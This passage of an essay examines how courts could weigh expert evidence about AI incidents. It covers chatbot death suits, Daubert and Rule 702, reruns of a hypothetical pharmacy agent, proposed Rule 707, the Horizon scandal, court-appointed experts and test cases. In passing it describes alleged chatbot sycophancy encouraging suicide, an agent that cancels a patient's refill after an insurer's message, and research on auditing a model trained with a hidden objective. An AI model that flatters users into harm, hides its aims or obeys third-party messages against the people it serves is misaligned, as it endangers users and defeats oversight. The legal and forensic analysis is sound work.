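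The coordinated cases include the suits over the deaths of Adam Raine and of Stein-Erik Soelberg's mother, whom he killed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists four other death claims, concerning users aged 17 to 48. The rest mainly allege psychological harm. In October 2026, the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who killed himself, filed another suit. The father's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) expect it to join the group. None of these cases seems to have a public trial date.

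If one of these cases reaches a jury, the argument that it is too complex for jurors will be weaker than in many cases about AI. Jurors can read what the chatbot wrote and judge for themselves whether it sounds like encouragement to die. They would need help to understand how OpenAI trained and tested GPT-4o, which the claimants say the company released despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. The hardest question would be whether the person would have died anyway. A psychiatrist could help jurors consider that question but could not settle it.

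The product's form may also affect whom jurors blame. Minjoo Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine*, found that people who see an AI system as having a mind are more inclined to blame the system. A court can't hold a chatbot liable, so jurors who blame it would have to decide how much of that blame belongs to the company that made it.

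## Opposing expert witnesses

If the pharmacy case goes to trial, the family will need at least a doctor to say whether the missed tablets brought on the stroke and a computer scientist to explain what the reruns show about the agent. The vendor will hire its own experts. The judge or jury must then decide which experts to believe, despite knowing far less about the subject than any of them.

### How the parties choose and pay experts

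Lawyers often talk to several experts before hiring one. They usually pay by the hour, and American ethics rules forbid a fee that depends on the result. In a federal case, an expert hired to testify must give the other side a signed report with every opinion, the reasons and data behind it, the expert's recent publications and testimony, and the fee. The other side's lawyers can question the expert under oath before trial and again in front of the jury.

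These rules mostly cover experts who will testify. If a party decides not to call a consultant as a witness, the consultant's findings generally stay private. The vendor could therefore pay for five rerun studies, present the most favourable one and withhold the other four.

Choosing among honest experts can have a similar effect. Suppose ten equally competent doctors each estimate the chance that the missed tablets caused the stroke, and their estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the highest estimate will be about 15 points above the middle of the curve and the lowest about 15 points below. If the family hires the doctor with the highest estimate and the vendor hires the one with the lowest, the jury will hear two experts about 31 points apart, even though both gave their honest opinions.

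### What the judge lets the jury hear

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families blamed birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The Supreme Court told federal judges to act as gatekeepers who keep unreliable scientific testimony from the jury, and suggested what they should ask:

- Can anyone test the theory or technique, and has anyone done so?
- Has it gone through peer review and publication?
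- What is its known or potential rate of error?
- Do standards control how people use it?
- Do scientists in the field generally accept it?

When the case returned to the Ninth Circuit, the court excluded the families' experts, partly because their evidence did not show that Bendectin more than doubled the risk.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now applies the same kind of screening to every expert, scientific or not. The party offering the expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. According to the committee notes in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), many courts had wrongly let the jury decide whether the facts were sufficient and whether the methods were reliably applied. An amendment effective December 2023 therefore states that the judge must find it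 "more likely than not" that each requirement is met before the jury hears the expert.

The amendment also requires each opinion to stay within what the method can support. Forensic experts had been a particular worry. According to *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, Eric Lander, who co-chaired a White House review of forensic science, once asked whether the rules committee could "change a comma" in Rule 702 as an excuse to add a long note on forensic evidence. He was told it could not. The note eventually issued with the amendment advises judges to ask for an estimate of the method's error rate where possible, and warns experts against claiming certainty when their method is subjective.

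To pass this test, a party has to show only that its expert's opinion is reliable, not that it is correct, so a judge can admit two experts who contradict each other. The 2000 committee note says that judges seldom exclude experts and that cross-examination remains the normal way to attack "shaky but admissible evidence".

State courts have their own rules, though many resemble Rule 702. New York courts mainly ask whether a new scientific method is generally accepted. California courts, where the largest group of chatbot cases is pending, ask this too, and can also exclude opinions that are speculative or lack a sound basis.

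### Would a judge admit reruns or readings of a model's internal activity?

The table applies the *Daubert* questions to the two kinds of evidence that an expert on model forensics might offer.

| Question | Resampling | Reading internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone test it? | Yes, if the other side can run the same model version | Partly: researchers can plant a known motive in a model and see whether the tools find it |
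| Peer review and publication | Some, mostly recent | Some, with much of the work coming from AI developers |
| Error rate | Easy to calculate for chance variation, mostly unknown for unrealistic edits or simulated tools | Unknown for real incidents |
| Standards | No settled rules on how many reruns to do, what to edit or who grades them | No settled rules, and results may not carry over from one model to another |
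| General acceptance | Strong for showing how often behaviour changes, weaker for inferring a motive | Weak as evidence on its own |

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran something close to an error-rate study in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. Four teams are too few for a useful error rate, but many more such trials could produce one.

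A judge would probably admit a careful resampling study but limit what the expert could conclude from it. The expert could give the cancellation rates with and without the insurer's message, and explain how those rates bound the probability that the message was necessary. The rates would not support testimony that the agent obeyed the insurer. Judges also ask whether an expert has dealt with obvious alternative explanations, and an expert who had only tried deleting the whole message would have done little to rule them out.

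Readings of internal activity are harder to defend. The vendor's lawyer could quote Anthropic, which treated its own readings as inconclusive by themselves. A judge might still let an expert use such readings to support a conclusion drawn from reruns. But a translation such as "building a justification for continuing" sounds like a confession, and jurors could give it far too much weight, since its error rate is unknown.

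### Can opposing experts correct each other?

The best argument for party experts is that each side has a strong motive to find the other's errors. An opponent's expert has a reason to keep looking after a study seems sound, when a neutral reviewer might stop. This should help jurors notice faults they tend to miss on their own, such as a second factor that changed along with the one being tested.

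In a mock trial study, Levett and Kovera (2008) varied the quality of one expert's research and whether an opposing expert criticised it. The criticism made jurors more sceptical of the first expert whether or not the research was flawed. If that holds in real trials, a vendor could make jurors doubt a good rerun study by hiring an expert to criticise it.

Experts may also lean towards the side that hired them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts scored each offender on two scales that courts use to judge how dangerous someone is.

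Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they worked for the defence. On a psychopathy checklist, which calls for judgments about traits such as remorse, the gap was between 0.55 and 0.85 standard deviations for three of the four offenders. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a gap of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The gap was smaller on the other scale, which relies mostly on facts such as age and past convictions.

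The researchers assigned each expert to a side, so the differences can't have come from lawyers choosing sympathetic experts. In a real case, that selection would add to the differences. The study concerns psychologists, and counting cancellations leaves less room for judgment than rating remorse. But someone still has to choose the edits, where each rerun starts and what counts as a harmful action, and those choices could also favor the side the expert works for.

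Money widens the gap between the sides. A model developer has its own engineers, its own computers and the exact model, while the family has to pay for experts and computing and ask for access to the model. The family may also struggle to find an expert. Few people know how to investigate a model's behaviour, and many of them work or have worked for AI companies, own shares in them or depend on them for research access. An independent academic might hesitate to testify against a company whose models she needs for her research. A judge can appoint a neutral expert, but that person would come from the same small group.

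### AI output offered without an expert

Experts now use AI themselves. In September 2026, CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* described a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which an expert used ChatGPT to help create his report. Under Rule 702, an expert who relies on a tool such as ChatGPT has to show that it is reliable.

It is less clear what happens if nobody calls an expert. A police officer might run a face-recognition program and report the match without knowing how the program works. In the pharmacy case, the vendor might run the log through another language model and have an office manager present the model's conclusion that the pharmacist was to blame.

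The federal courts' advisory committee on evidence proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The version it published in August 2025, reprinted in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The proposal exempted "simple scientific instruments".

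The proposal would cover only some of what an AI system produces. A lawyer who offers the log to prove that the agent sent the command to cancel the refill isn't offering an expert opinion, because the command is part of what happened. But if the vendor later asks the agent why it cancelled and presents its answer as the true explanation, that answer serves as an expert opinion. The evidence that models give different reasons depending on how investigators question them is a good argument for screening such answers.

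The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline, according to its chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. Three supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The objections pointed in different directions:

- The Justice Department, which had cast the only vote against publishing the draft, argued that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed speculative future needs, as Williams (2026), in *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, explains.
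- The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence. Other critics feared that it would give parties a way to use AI output without calling an expert at all.
- Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and some found the exemption for simple instruments too vague.

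On the other side, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* endorsed the rule because AI output often works like expert testimony.

The committee's May 2026 revision of the draft refers to "artificial intelligence", drops the exemption for instruments and requires notice to the other side. It would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The accompanying note advises judges to ask what records the system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the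 system.

According to the note, when nobody can explain how an AI system works, the judge should in most cases find that the party has not proved the method reliable, unless an expert can describe how the system was trained and show, for example through validation studies, that it rarely errs. The note attributes the problem to machines that have "developed the ability to program" themselves, which is misleading, because ordinary training is enough to make a language model's workings hard to explain. It is sensible to allow validation studies, since a low error rate in similar cases can be good evidence that a method is reliable even if nobody can explain it.

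The committee decided not to publish the revised draft for comment until technology experts had discussed it. The committee met in Boston on October 15, and by early November Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

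*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) summarises a different solution, proposed by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin. The hearsay rule, which has many exceptions, generally bars witnesses from repeating what another person told them as proof that it is true. Bellin would extend the rule to statements by AI, so an officer could not simply testify that ChatGPT had identified the culprit. The committee had considered the hearsay rule a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a machine. Bellin replies that the existing exceptions are well suited to separating AI statements that courts should admit from those they should exclude.

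### The Post Office and Horizon

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, a prosecutor relying on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered this requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed it. After the repeal, a defendant had to produce some evidence of a fault before the prosecution had to prove that there was none.

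In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by a company that became part of Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run local branches, had to cover certain shortfalls in their accounts. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office demanded the money and often prosecuted. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office itself brought most of these cases.

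Seema Misra's trial in 2010 had an expert on each side. The Post Office accused her of stealing about £74,000. Her expert, Charles McLachlan, could suggest ways the Horizon accounting system might have failed but lacked the records to show that it had. Judges had turned down her requests to halt the case over undisclosed evidence. The prosecution's expert was Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer. The jury heard about one known bug, but nobody told the defence about another, which Jenkins had described in a document weeks earlier. The jury convicted Misra, and she went to prison while pregnant.

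Misra needed Fujitsu's records to find a fault, but the courts wanted signs of a fault before they would take her requests for records seriously.

Horizon's general reliability was also much weaker evidence that a shortfall was real than it seemed. Suppose, using invented figures, that in a given month a bug creates a false shortfall in 1 branch in 10,000 and a subpostmaster steals money in another 1 in 10,000. Horizon's figures would be correct for 99.99% of branches, yet half of the shortfalls it reported would be false. The court needed to know what share of shortfalls came from bugs, and it could not infer that from a presumption that computers usually work.

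#### *Bates v Post Office*

The defects came out in a civil case. Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, led a claim by about 550 people, which outside investors funded. The claimants sought Fujitsu's Known Error Log, a record of Horizon's faults and how support staff should handle them. The Post Office resisted, at first questioning whether the log was relevant and even whether it existed. The claimants eventually obtained thousands of entries and a much larger collection of incident reports.

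Jason Coyne, the claimants' expert, and Robert Worden, the Post Office's, both examined this material. Worden argued from statistics that bugs could explain only a tiny part of the claimants' losses. Coyne concentrated on what the records showed had gone wrong. In a joint statement, they agreed that there was strong evidence of 12 to 29 separate bugs that had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that staff could change branch data remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied.

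In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that the original Horizon system was not remotely robust and that bugs had caused false shortfalls. He rejected Worden's statistical approach and called the Post Office's position "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

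Both trials had opposing experts, so the adversarial format alone does not explain why only one exposed the defects. The claimants in *Bates* had the error logs, a witness from inside Fujitsu, enough money for a long lawsuit, and hundreds of similar cases to compare. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but most of that went to legal and funding costs, leaving the claimants with roughly £20,000 each on average.

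#### Replacing the presumption

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the rule for criminal cases. The consultation closed that April and did not change the law. The ministry suggested leaving out routine digital material such as text messages and breathalyser readings. This raises the same difficulty as the American exemption for simple instruments, because even a device that looks as simple as a breathalyser can contain significant errors in its code.

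In *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021), Marshall, Christie and colleagues propose two stages. First, the party relying on a computer record would disclose routine documents such as known error logs, change records and audits. Second, if these raised doubts about the record, that party would have to prove the record was reliable. A defendant like Misra would then no longer have to show a fault to get the documents that could reveal one, and the process would cost less than a full trial of every system.

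The presumption suits an AI agent even less well. It might be reasonable to presume that the log recorded the time of the cancellation correctly. But if the agent cancels this refill in 5% of runs, it can do so without any malfunction, and the presumption doesn't help explain why it did. For a language model, the closest equivalent to Horizon's error log would be the developer's test results, change logs and reports of similar behaviour elsewhere.

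### Joint statements and experts who answer together

English civil courts can order opposing experts to meet and write down what they agree on, what they dispute and why. An expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the party paying them. The experts' agreement does not bind the parties unless they accept it, but a party that rejects its own expert's concessions is in a weak position. In *Bates*, the range of 12 to 29 bugs narrowed the dispute more than two separate reports would have.

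Some courts have the experts testify together, a practice called concurrent evidence or, informally, "hot-tubbing". Australian tribunals and courts developed it, and England added it to its civil procedure rules in 2013. The judge usually works through the disputed points in the experts' joint statement. Each expert answers the same question, comments on the other's answer and may question the other directly. Lawyers can then cross-examine.

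Most studies of concurrent evidence rely on participants' opinions of it. An evaluation by Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal (2005) found that its members generally thought the procedure made competing opinions easier to compare, but its effects on the length of hearings were less consistent. Hazel Genn (2012) studied a pilot in Manchester, England, and heard mostly favourable views from judges, lawyers and experts, though few cases had used the procedure. A Civil Justice Council survey (2016) also found that judges who had tried it generally thought it saved time and helped them decide. None of these studies shows that it made judges' findings more accurate, and a confident expert may still be more persuasive than a better-informed one.

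American judges occasionally use concurrent evidence, mainly when there is no jury. In the pharmacy case, it could help most before the trial. The experts could agree on the edits to the insurer's message, the number of reruns and the definition of a cancellation before either saw a result. Neither side could then present the best of five private studies as if it were the only one, and the experts could spend their time in court interpreting the counts. This would work only if the developer still had the right version of the model and let both experts run it.

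## Neutral experts, science panels and special masters appointed by courts

If the experts in the pharmacy case can't agree on how to rerun the agent, a federal judge can appoint a neutral expert to testify, take advice from a specialist, or hand part of the work to a special master. American judges rarely appoint their own experts, but they did so in the mass litigation over silicone breast implants. Special masters decided a similar dispute over vaccines and autism.

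### What each appointee does

In the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Rule 706. Court-Appointed Expert Witnesses* (U.S. Code) lets a judge appoint a neutral expert as a witness, with or without a request from the parties, and ask them to suggest names. The expert must tell both sides what she found, and either side can question her under oath before and during the trial. The parties can still call their own experts.

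A technical adviser helps the judge understand the evidence but doesn't give evidence. No rule of evidence sets out this role, so judges appoint advisers under their general power to do what their job requires. The parties have no automatic right to question an adviser or even to see the advice. In 1988 an appeals court said such appointments should be "hen's teeth rare" (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, *Neutral Science Panels*, 2001).

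Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 53. Masters*, a special master can perform any duties the parties consent to. Without their consent, a master can find facts only on issues that the judge would decide without a jury, and only in exceptional conditions or to work out complicated accounts or damages. A master can also deal with pretrial and post-trial matters that no available judge could handle effectively and in time, such as a long series of disputes over a vendor's logs.

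| | Neutral expert | Technical adviser | Special master |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Possible task in the pharmacy case** | Rerun the agent and report the counts | Explain resampling to the judge | Rule on which logs the vendor must produce |
| **Can the parties question this person?** | Yes, under oath | Only if the judge allows it | They can argue before the master and object to the findings |
| **Who pays?** | Usually the parties, in shares the judge chooses | Usually the parties | The parties, or a fund at stake in the case |
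| **Must the judge or jury agree?** | No | No | No: the judge decides afresh any factual finding that a party objects to, unless the parties have agreed otherwise |

A judge can order one side to pay a neutral expert's whole fee in advance and then divide the cost differently at the end of the case. The vendor might therefore have to pay for an expert the patient's family could not afford. Public money is available for neutral experts mainly in criminal cases and in cases where the government takes somebody's land.

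Courts elsewhere appoint experts more readily. In Germany, the court normally chooses the expert, and the parties can object to the choice and question the expert's report. English civil judges can require both sides to jointly instruct a single expert.

### Why American judges rarely appoint their own experts

The fullest figures on how often judges appoint experts are old. *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993) surveyed every active federal trial judge for the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency. Of the 431 who replied, 86 (20%) had appointed an expert under Rule 706, and about half of those had done so only once. Yet 87% of the judges who gave an opinion thought such experts could help in at least some cases.

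The researchers asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare. Fifty saw an appointment as an extraordinary measure, and 39 cited respect for the adversarial system. Fewer mentioned the difficulty of finding a neutral expert, getting the expert paid, or realising early enough that they needed one. The parties rarely proposed an appointment; the judge had suggested it in 54 of the 61 cases for which the researchers had an answer.

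Judges usually appointed an expert when the adversarial system had failed. In some cases, two apparently competent experts had contradicted each other on almost everything. In others, one side had no expert, typically because it couldn't afford one. A family suing over the pharmacy agent could easily face either problem.

One of the cases closely resembles a dispute over access to a model. Opponents of a planned school for disabled children said that the site lay on a seismic fault, but the defendants had denied them access to testing that might have settled the matter. The judge was unwilling to decide a question of children's safety by ruling that the opponents had failed to prove their claim. He reopened the case after the trial and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The court ordered the tests, which ruled out the danger, and the school went ahead. A judge could similarly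 order a vendor to let a neutral expert rerun its agent.

Later writers still describe the practice as uncommon. In *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*, Sidak (2013), who had served as a neutral expert on damages, calls it a "solution rarely employed". The legal guide *Court-Appointed Experts Under Fed. R. Evid. 706* reports growing use in bankruptcy cases but continued reluctance elsewhere.

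### Does the choice of expert decide the case?

One judge told Cecil and Willging that "to appoint an expert is to decide the case". Their results give this view some support. Of 58 judges who said whether the outcome matched the neutral expert's advice, only two said it did not. In a series of asbestos trials, juries agreed with the court's expert about whether the claimant had an asbestos-related disease in 13 of 16 cases.

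A decision that agrees with a court-appointed expert doesn't show that the expert swayed the judge or jury, who might have reached the same conclusion alone. Judges also tend to appoint experts when the evidence is evenly balanced or missing, and any credible new evidence is then likely to tip the result. In a mock trial experiment that Cecil and Willging cite, jurors gave an expert no more weight when they knew the court had appointed her.

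The committee that drafted Rule 706 nevertheless acknowledged a fear that court-appointed experts "acquire an aura of infallibility to which they are not entitled". The rule lets the judge decide whether to tell the jury who appointed the expert. The Tennessee Courts' *Rule 706* goes further and generally bars judges from choosing their own experts on issues that a jury will decide. Hiding the appointment seems a poor solution, since jurors have good reason to want to know who is paying each witness. The judge could disclose the appointment and explain that a neutral expert can be wrong.

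A neutral expert can be wrong without being biased. In the earlier example of ten doctors and the stroke, a neutral doctor drawn at random from the same profession would be more than 10 percentage points from the middle of the bell curve about a third of the time. If the two sides hired the doctors with the highest and lowest of the ten estimates, a jury that averaged the two would be that far off only about 2% of the time, because the two extremes tend to miss by similar amounts in opposite directions.

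So a single neutral expert is not necessarily more accurate than two partisan ones. But the calculation assumes that both sides can afford to search equally hard for an expert, and that the jury gives the two experts equal weight. If the family can afford only the first doctor who agrees to testify, the advantage of having two partisan experts disappears. Appointing several neutral experts would also improve accuracy. The average of four independent estimates would be off by more than 10 points only about 5% of the time.

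Model forensics is a small field, though, and four researchers who learned the same methods at the same few laboratories could share a mistake. A judge would be wise to choose experts who disagree about how far to trust a model's written reasoning, and to let the parties object to the choices before the panel starts work.

### Disputes about software

Six of the cases in the 1993 study needed experts in computer hardware or software. One judge admitted he had been "in almost total ignorance" of the subject. In the best-known early example, *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), the judge appointed Randall Davis, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to help compare two companies' programs. Altai had unknowingly used code that an employee brought from Computer Associates, and later rewrote its program without that code. The judge found that the first version infringed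 copyright and the rewritten one did not. The appeals court approved of the judge's reliance on Davis.

New Jersey's Supreme Court used a special master, the retired judge Michael Patrick King, to investigate a breathalyser in *State v. Chun* (2008). King heard months of evidence, then held further hearings after software firms working for each side examined the machine's source code. The firms found an error that could produce a wrong result when the machine needed a third breath sample. The court accepted the breathalyser as generally reliable but ordered changes to its software. Using both the firms and a special master worked well because the firms had an incentive to look for faults or explain them away, and King had no stake in the result.

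A judge can delegate only some work to a special master. In 1997, a federal judge asked the law professor Lawrence Lessig, as special master, to find the facts and propose legal conclusions in a dispute over Microsoft's bundling of its web browser with Windows. An appeals court cancelled the appointment the next year because the case's complexity alone did not justify giving Lessig its central questions. Narrower tasks cause less trouble. When Waymo accused Uber in 2017 of stealing trade secrets about self-driving cars, the judge appointed a lawyer, John Cooper, to manage disputes over evidence. In the OpenAI copyright litigation, a magistrate judge has managed many of these disputes, which spares the parties the cost of a special master.

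Courts also use neutral specialists to supervise a company after a ruling. In December 2025, Judge Amit Mehta set out rules for a technical committee to help enforce his judgment against Google for monopolising internet search. Its members need expertise in fields such as software engineering and AI, and must not have worked recently for Google or its competitors. This shows that a court order can set detailed requirements for expertise and independence, although the committee is not a model for reconstructing an incident because it oversees Google's future conduct.

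A neutral expert could be especially useful where a model is a trade secret. She could work on the developer's premises and report the counts, so the family's own expert would not need to see the weights. The family would have to trust her choice of edits, so the judge should let both sides comment on her plan before she runs anything.

### The silicone breast implant cases

American women began suing over silicone breast implants before much research had tested whether the implants caused disease. In 1984, a jury awarded Maria Stern about $1.7 million for an autoimmune disease. In December 1991, a federal jury awarded Mariann Hopkins $7.3 million after finding that a ruptured implant had given her a permanent immune system disease, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$7.3 Million Awarded in Lawsuit Over Dow Corning Breast Implants*. The largest award, $25 million, went to Pamela Johnson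 of Houston in 1992.

Johnson had no recognised autoimmune disease. According to Schleiter's *Silicone Breast Implant Litigation* (2010), her lawyers conceded that her symptoms, which included fatigue, headaches and aching joints, could also fit a bad bout of flu. One of them asked the jury to hold the manufacturer liable unless the company could prove it had known its implants were safe, which reversed the usual burden of proof. Thousands of other women sued, and the manufacturers offered billions of dollars to settle.

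A study in 1994 and a larger one in 1995 found no increase in connective tissue diseases, such as lupus, among women with breast implants. But lawyers could still find experts to testify that silicone caused disease, and each jury heard the question afresh.

#### Four advisers in Oregon

In 1996, Judge Robert Jones had about 70 of these cases in Oregon, and the manufacturers asked him to exclude the claimants' experts under the *Daubert* rules. He describes how he handled the request in his *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* opinion (Jones, 1996). He appointed specialists in epidemiology, rheumatology, immunology and chemistry as technical advisers, with the help of his cousin, a medical professor who screened dozens of candidates. Jones told Hooper and colleagues that he did not think the family connection had caused any problems, but a judge who wants the losing side to trust the process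 should have someone other than a relative screen the candidates.

At a four-day hearing, the lawyers, the judge and the advisers who had joined by then questioned the parties' experts. Jones then asked the advisers in writing whether the data supported the experts' conclusions, and whether studies of recognised diseases were relevant to the "atypical" disease that many claimants said they had. Private advice is hard to challenge, so Jones agreed, at the claimants' request, to communicate with the advisers on the record and let the lawyers question them about their reports. These safeguards met much of the objection to technical advisers, although he let the lawyers ask only about the reports' scientific basis.

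Three advisers found little scientific support for the claimants' experts, but the epidemiologist generally thought that the experts' epidemiological opinions followed reasoning accepted in the field. Jones excluded those opinions anyway, because none of the 16 studies that the claimants relied on showed a large enough increase in risk to prove causation under Oregon law. He had asked for advice on the science, but he decided for himself what counted as proof, because that was a legal question.

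The process took about four months and cost around $76,000, which the parties paid. Jones suspended his ruling until a national panel could report, and the cases then settled. No appeals court reviewed his method.

#### The national science panel

Most of the federal cases were before Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama, who was managing their preparation for trial. They eventually numbered more than 27,000. Pointer had declined when a manufacturer suggested a national panel in 1994. In 1996 the claimants' lawyers asked for one because they feared that local panels like Jones's would stop their cases from reaching juries. The manufacturers by then opposed the idea, but Pointer granted the request and appointed an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a rheumatologist and a toxicologist under Rule 706.

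He asked them whether the scientific literature gave a basis for concluding that the implants caused certain diseases and symptoms, and whether reasonable scientists might disagree with their answers. The parties sent them more than 35 feet of documents. In November 1998 the panel reported that:

- studies of women with implants showed no association with any of the connective tissue diseases, or with all of them combined;
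- most of the animal evidence indicated that silicone did not make autoimmune disease more common or more severe;
- existing studies did not show that silicone caused a general abnormality in the types or functions of immune cells;
- many of the reported complaints were common among people without implants, and many of the studies had serious flaws.

The lawyers questioned the panel members under oath in February 1999 and discovered that one of them had asked a manufacturer to help fund a conference unrelated to implants. The Los Angeles Times' *Breast Implant Panel Accused of Conflict* identified the panelist as Peter Tugwell, a rheumatologist, and the manufacturer as Bristol-Myers Squibb. Pointer refused to remove Tugwell, finding that his work was unbiased and that the instructions on such contacts had been unclear. But he let the claimants' lawyers question Tugwell about the request at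 length on video. If a private adviser had made the same request, the parties would probably never have learned of it.

The panel took about three years from selection to final testimony. The experts cost nearly $940,000, their lawyers at least $1.16 million, and video editing about $165,000 by the end of 2000. The total was roughly $2.3 million, or $84 for each of the 27,000 cases. The Oregon advisers cost far less in total but more than $1,000 per case. A panel is therefore too expensive for one family suing over a pharmacy agent, but its cost per case could be low if the same agent had harmed thousands of patients.

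The report's effect is hard to separate from that of other research published at the time. According to Hooper and colleagues, cases kept settling at about the same rate, but for less money, because claims for diseases throughout the body had lost most of their value. Judges cited the report, along with other reviews, when they excluded experts who blamed such diseases on implants. In one case, the judge did not let the jury hear the panel's findings, and the jury awarded $10 million. The judge later overturned the verdict for lack of reliable scientific evidence.

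Pointer had intended the videos to be the panel's main product, so that the experts would not have to testify in thousands of trials. The editors were still working on them in March 2001, when few cases remained in which to use them. Delay would be a worse problem for a panel investigating an AI model, since the developer could retire the model long before the panel finished. The panel should therefore start by having the developer preserve a working copy.

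A panel's report can settle a question for thousands of cases and still leave a related one open. The breast implant panel seems to have been right about the question it faced, and the Institute of Medicine reached a similar conclusion in 1999. But in 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration reported a possible link between breast implants and a rare lymphoma, which the panel had not been asked about.

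### The vaccine court

The United States has a procedure for people who believe a vaccine injured them. Claimants don't have to prove that anyone was at fault, and a government fund pays those who succeed. Special masters attached to the US Court of Federal Claims decide the cases without a jury. They have more authority than a master under Rule 53, because a judge can set aside their findings of fact only if the findings are arbitrary or otherwise plainly unreasonable.

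From the late 1990s, more than 5,000 families claimed that vaccines had caused their children's autism. In 2002, the U.S. Court of Federal Claims set up the Omnibus Autism Proceeding to examine their common question. A committee of the families' lawyers proposed three theories, according to the court's *The Autism Proceedings*. The first blamed the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine combined with thimerosal, a mercury-containing preservative used in some other vaccines. The second blamed thimerosal alone, and the third blamed MMR alone. The committee dropped the third because it had already presented most of the relevant evidence under the first.

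The lawyers chose three test cases for each of the remaining theories, and three special masters took one case each. The families in the first group argued that thimerosal had weakened the children's immune systems, which allowed measles virus from the vaccine to cause autism. The record for these three cases included 50 expert reports, testimony from 28 experts and 939 medical articles, compared with about 10 articles in a typical vaccine case.

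In February 2009, all three special masters rejected the theory. Denise Vowell, who decided Colten Snyder's case, called his parents' theories "speculative and unpersuasive", according to the ABA Journal's *Special Court Finds Vaccine-Preservative Combination Didn't Cause Autism*. In March 2010, the special masters also rejected the theory about thimerosal alone. Judges upheld all three 2009 decisions, and a federal appeals court upheld the two that reached it. The special masters had heard much of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be. But large studies have also found no link between vaccines and autism.

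Unlike a jury, the special masters had to explain their decisions. Michelle Cedillo's family relied on a Dublin laboratory that reported finding measles virus in her intestinal tissue. Special Master George Hastings explained why he considered the laboratory's results unreliable, citing evidence of contamination among other reasons. Any other family that relied on the same laboratory could see which objections it would have to answer.

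The program also pays lawyers for reasonable claims that fail. *Decision Awarding Interim Fees* (Hastings, 2009) awarded three law firms about $1.45 million for their work on Michelle's case. The government objected that nobody yet knew whether the ruling in her case would help resolve any others. Hastings replied that the other families could now study that ruling, and predicted that the test cases would help resolve most or all of the remaining claims. His prediction proved broadly correct, and few of the families took the same theories further.

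### Test cases about one model version

In one respect, test cases should work even better for an AI model than for a vaccine, because all copies of a model version contain the same numbers, while two children can react differently to the same vaccine. If a neutral expert establishes how often a model version cancels a refill after reading a particular message, the result applies to every pharmacy that used that version with the same instructions and surrounding software. Families could share the cost of the reruns, and the developer would have to provide access only once.

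What varies is the context. Suppose that 200 families sue over the pharmacy agent, and that half of the patients have insurer A and half insurer B, whose messages use different wording. An expert reruns the agent with each message and without any, and works out the limits on the probability that the message was necessary for a cancellation, using the formula from the earlier reruns. (The figures are invented.)

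| Message | Cancels with it | Cancels without it | Probability that it was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer A's | 90% | 30% | 67% to 78% |
| Insurer B's | 35% | 30% | 14% to 100% |
| Equal mix of both | 62.5% | 30% | 52% to 100% |

A panel that tested only the mix would report that the message was probably necessary. That is correct for insurer A's patients, but the reruns alone don't establish it for insurer B's, whose families would need other evidence. If the court used one of insurer A's patients as its test case, it would overstate the evidence for the other patients even more. The court should ask the panel for separate results and use each patient's log to see which result applies. A family whose log no longer exists may have to rely on the average.

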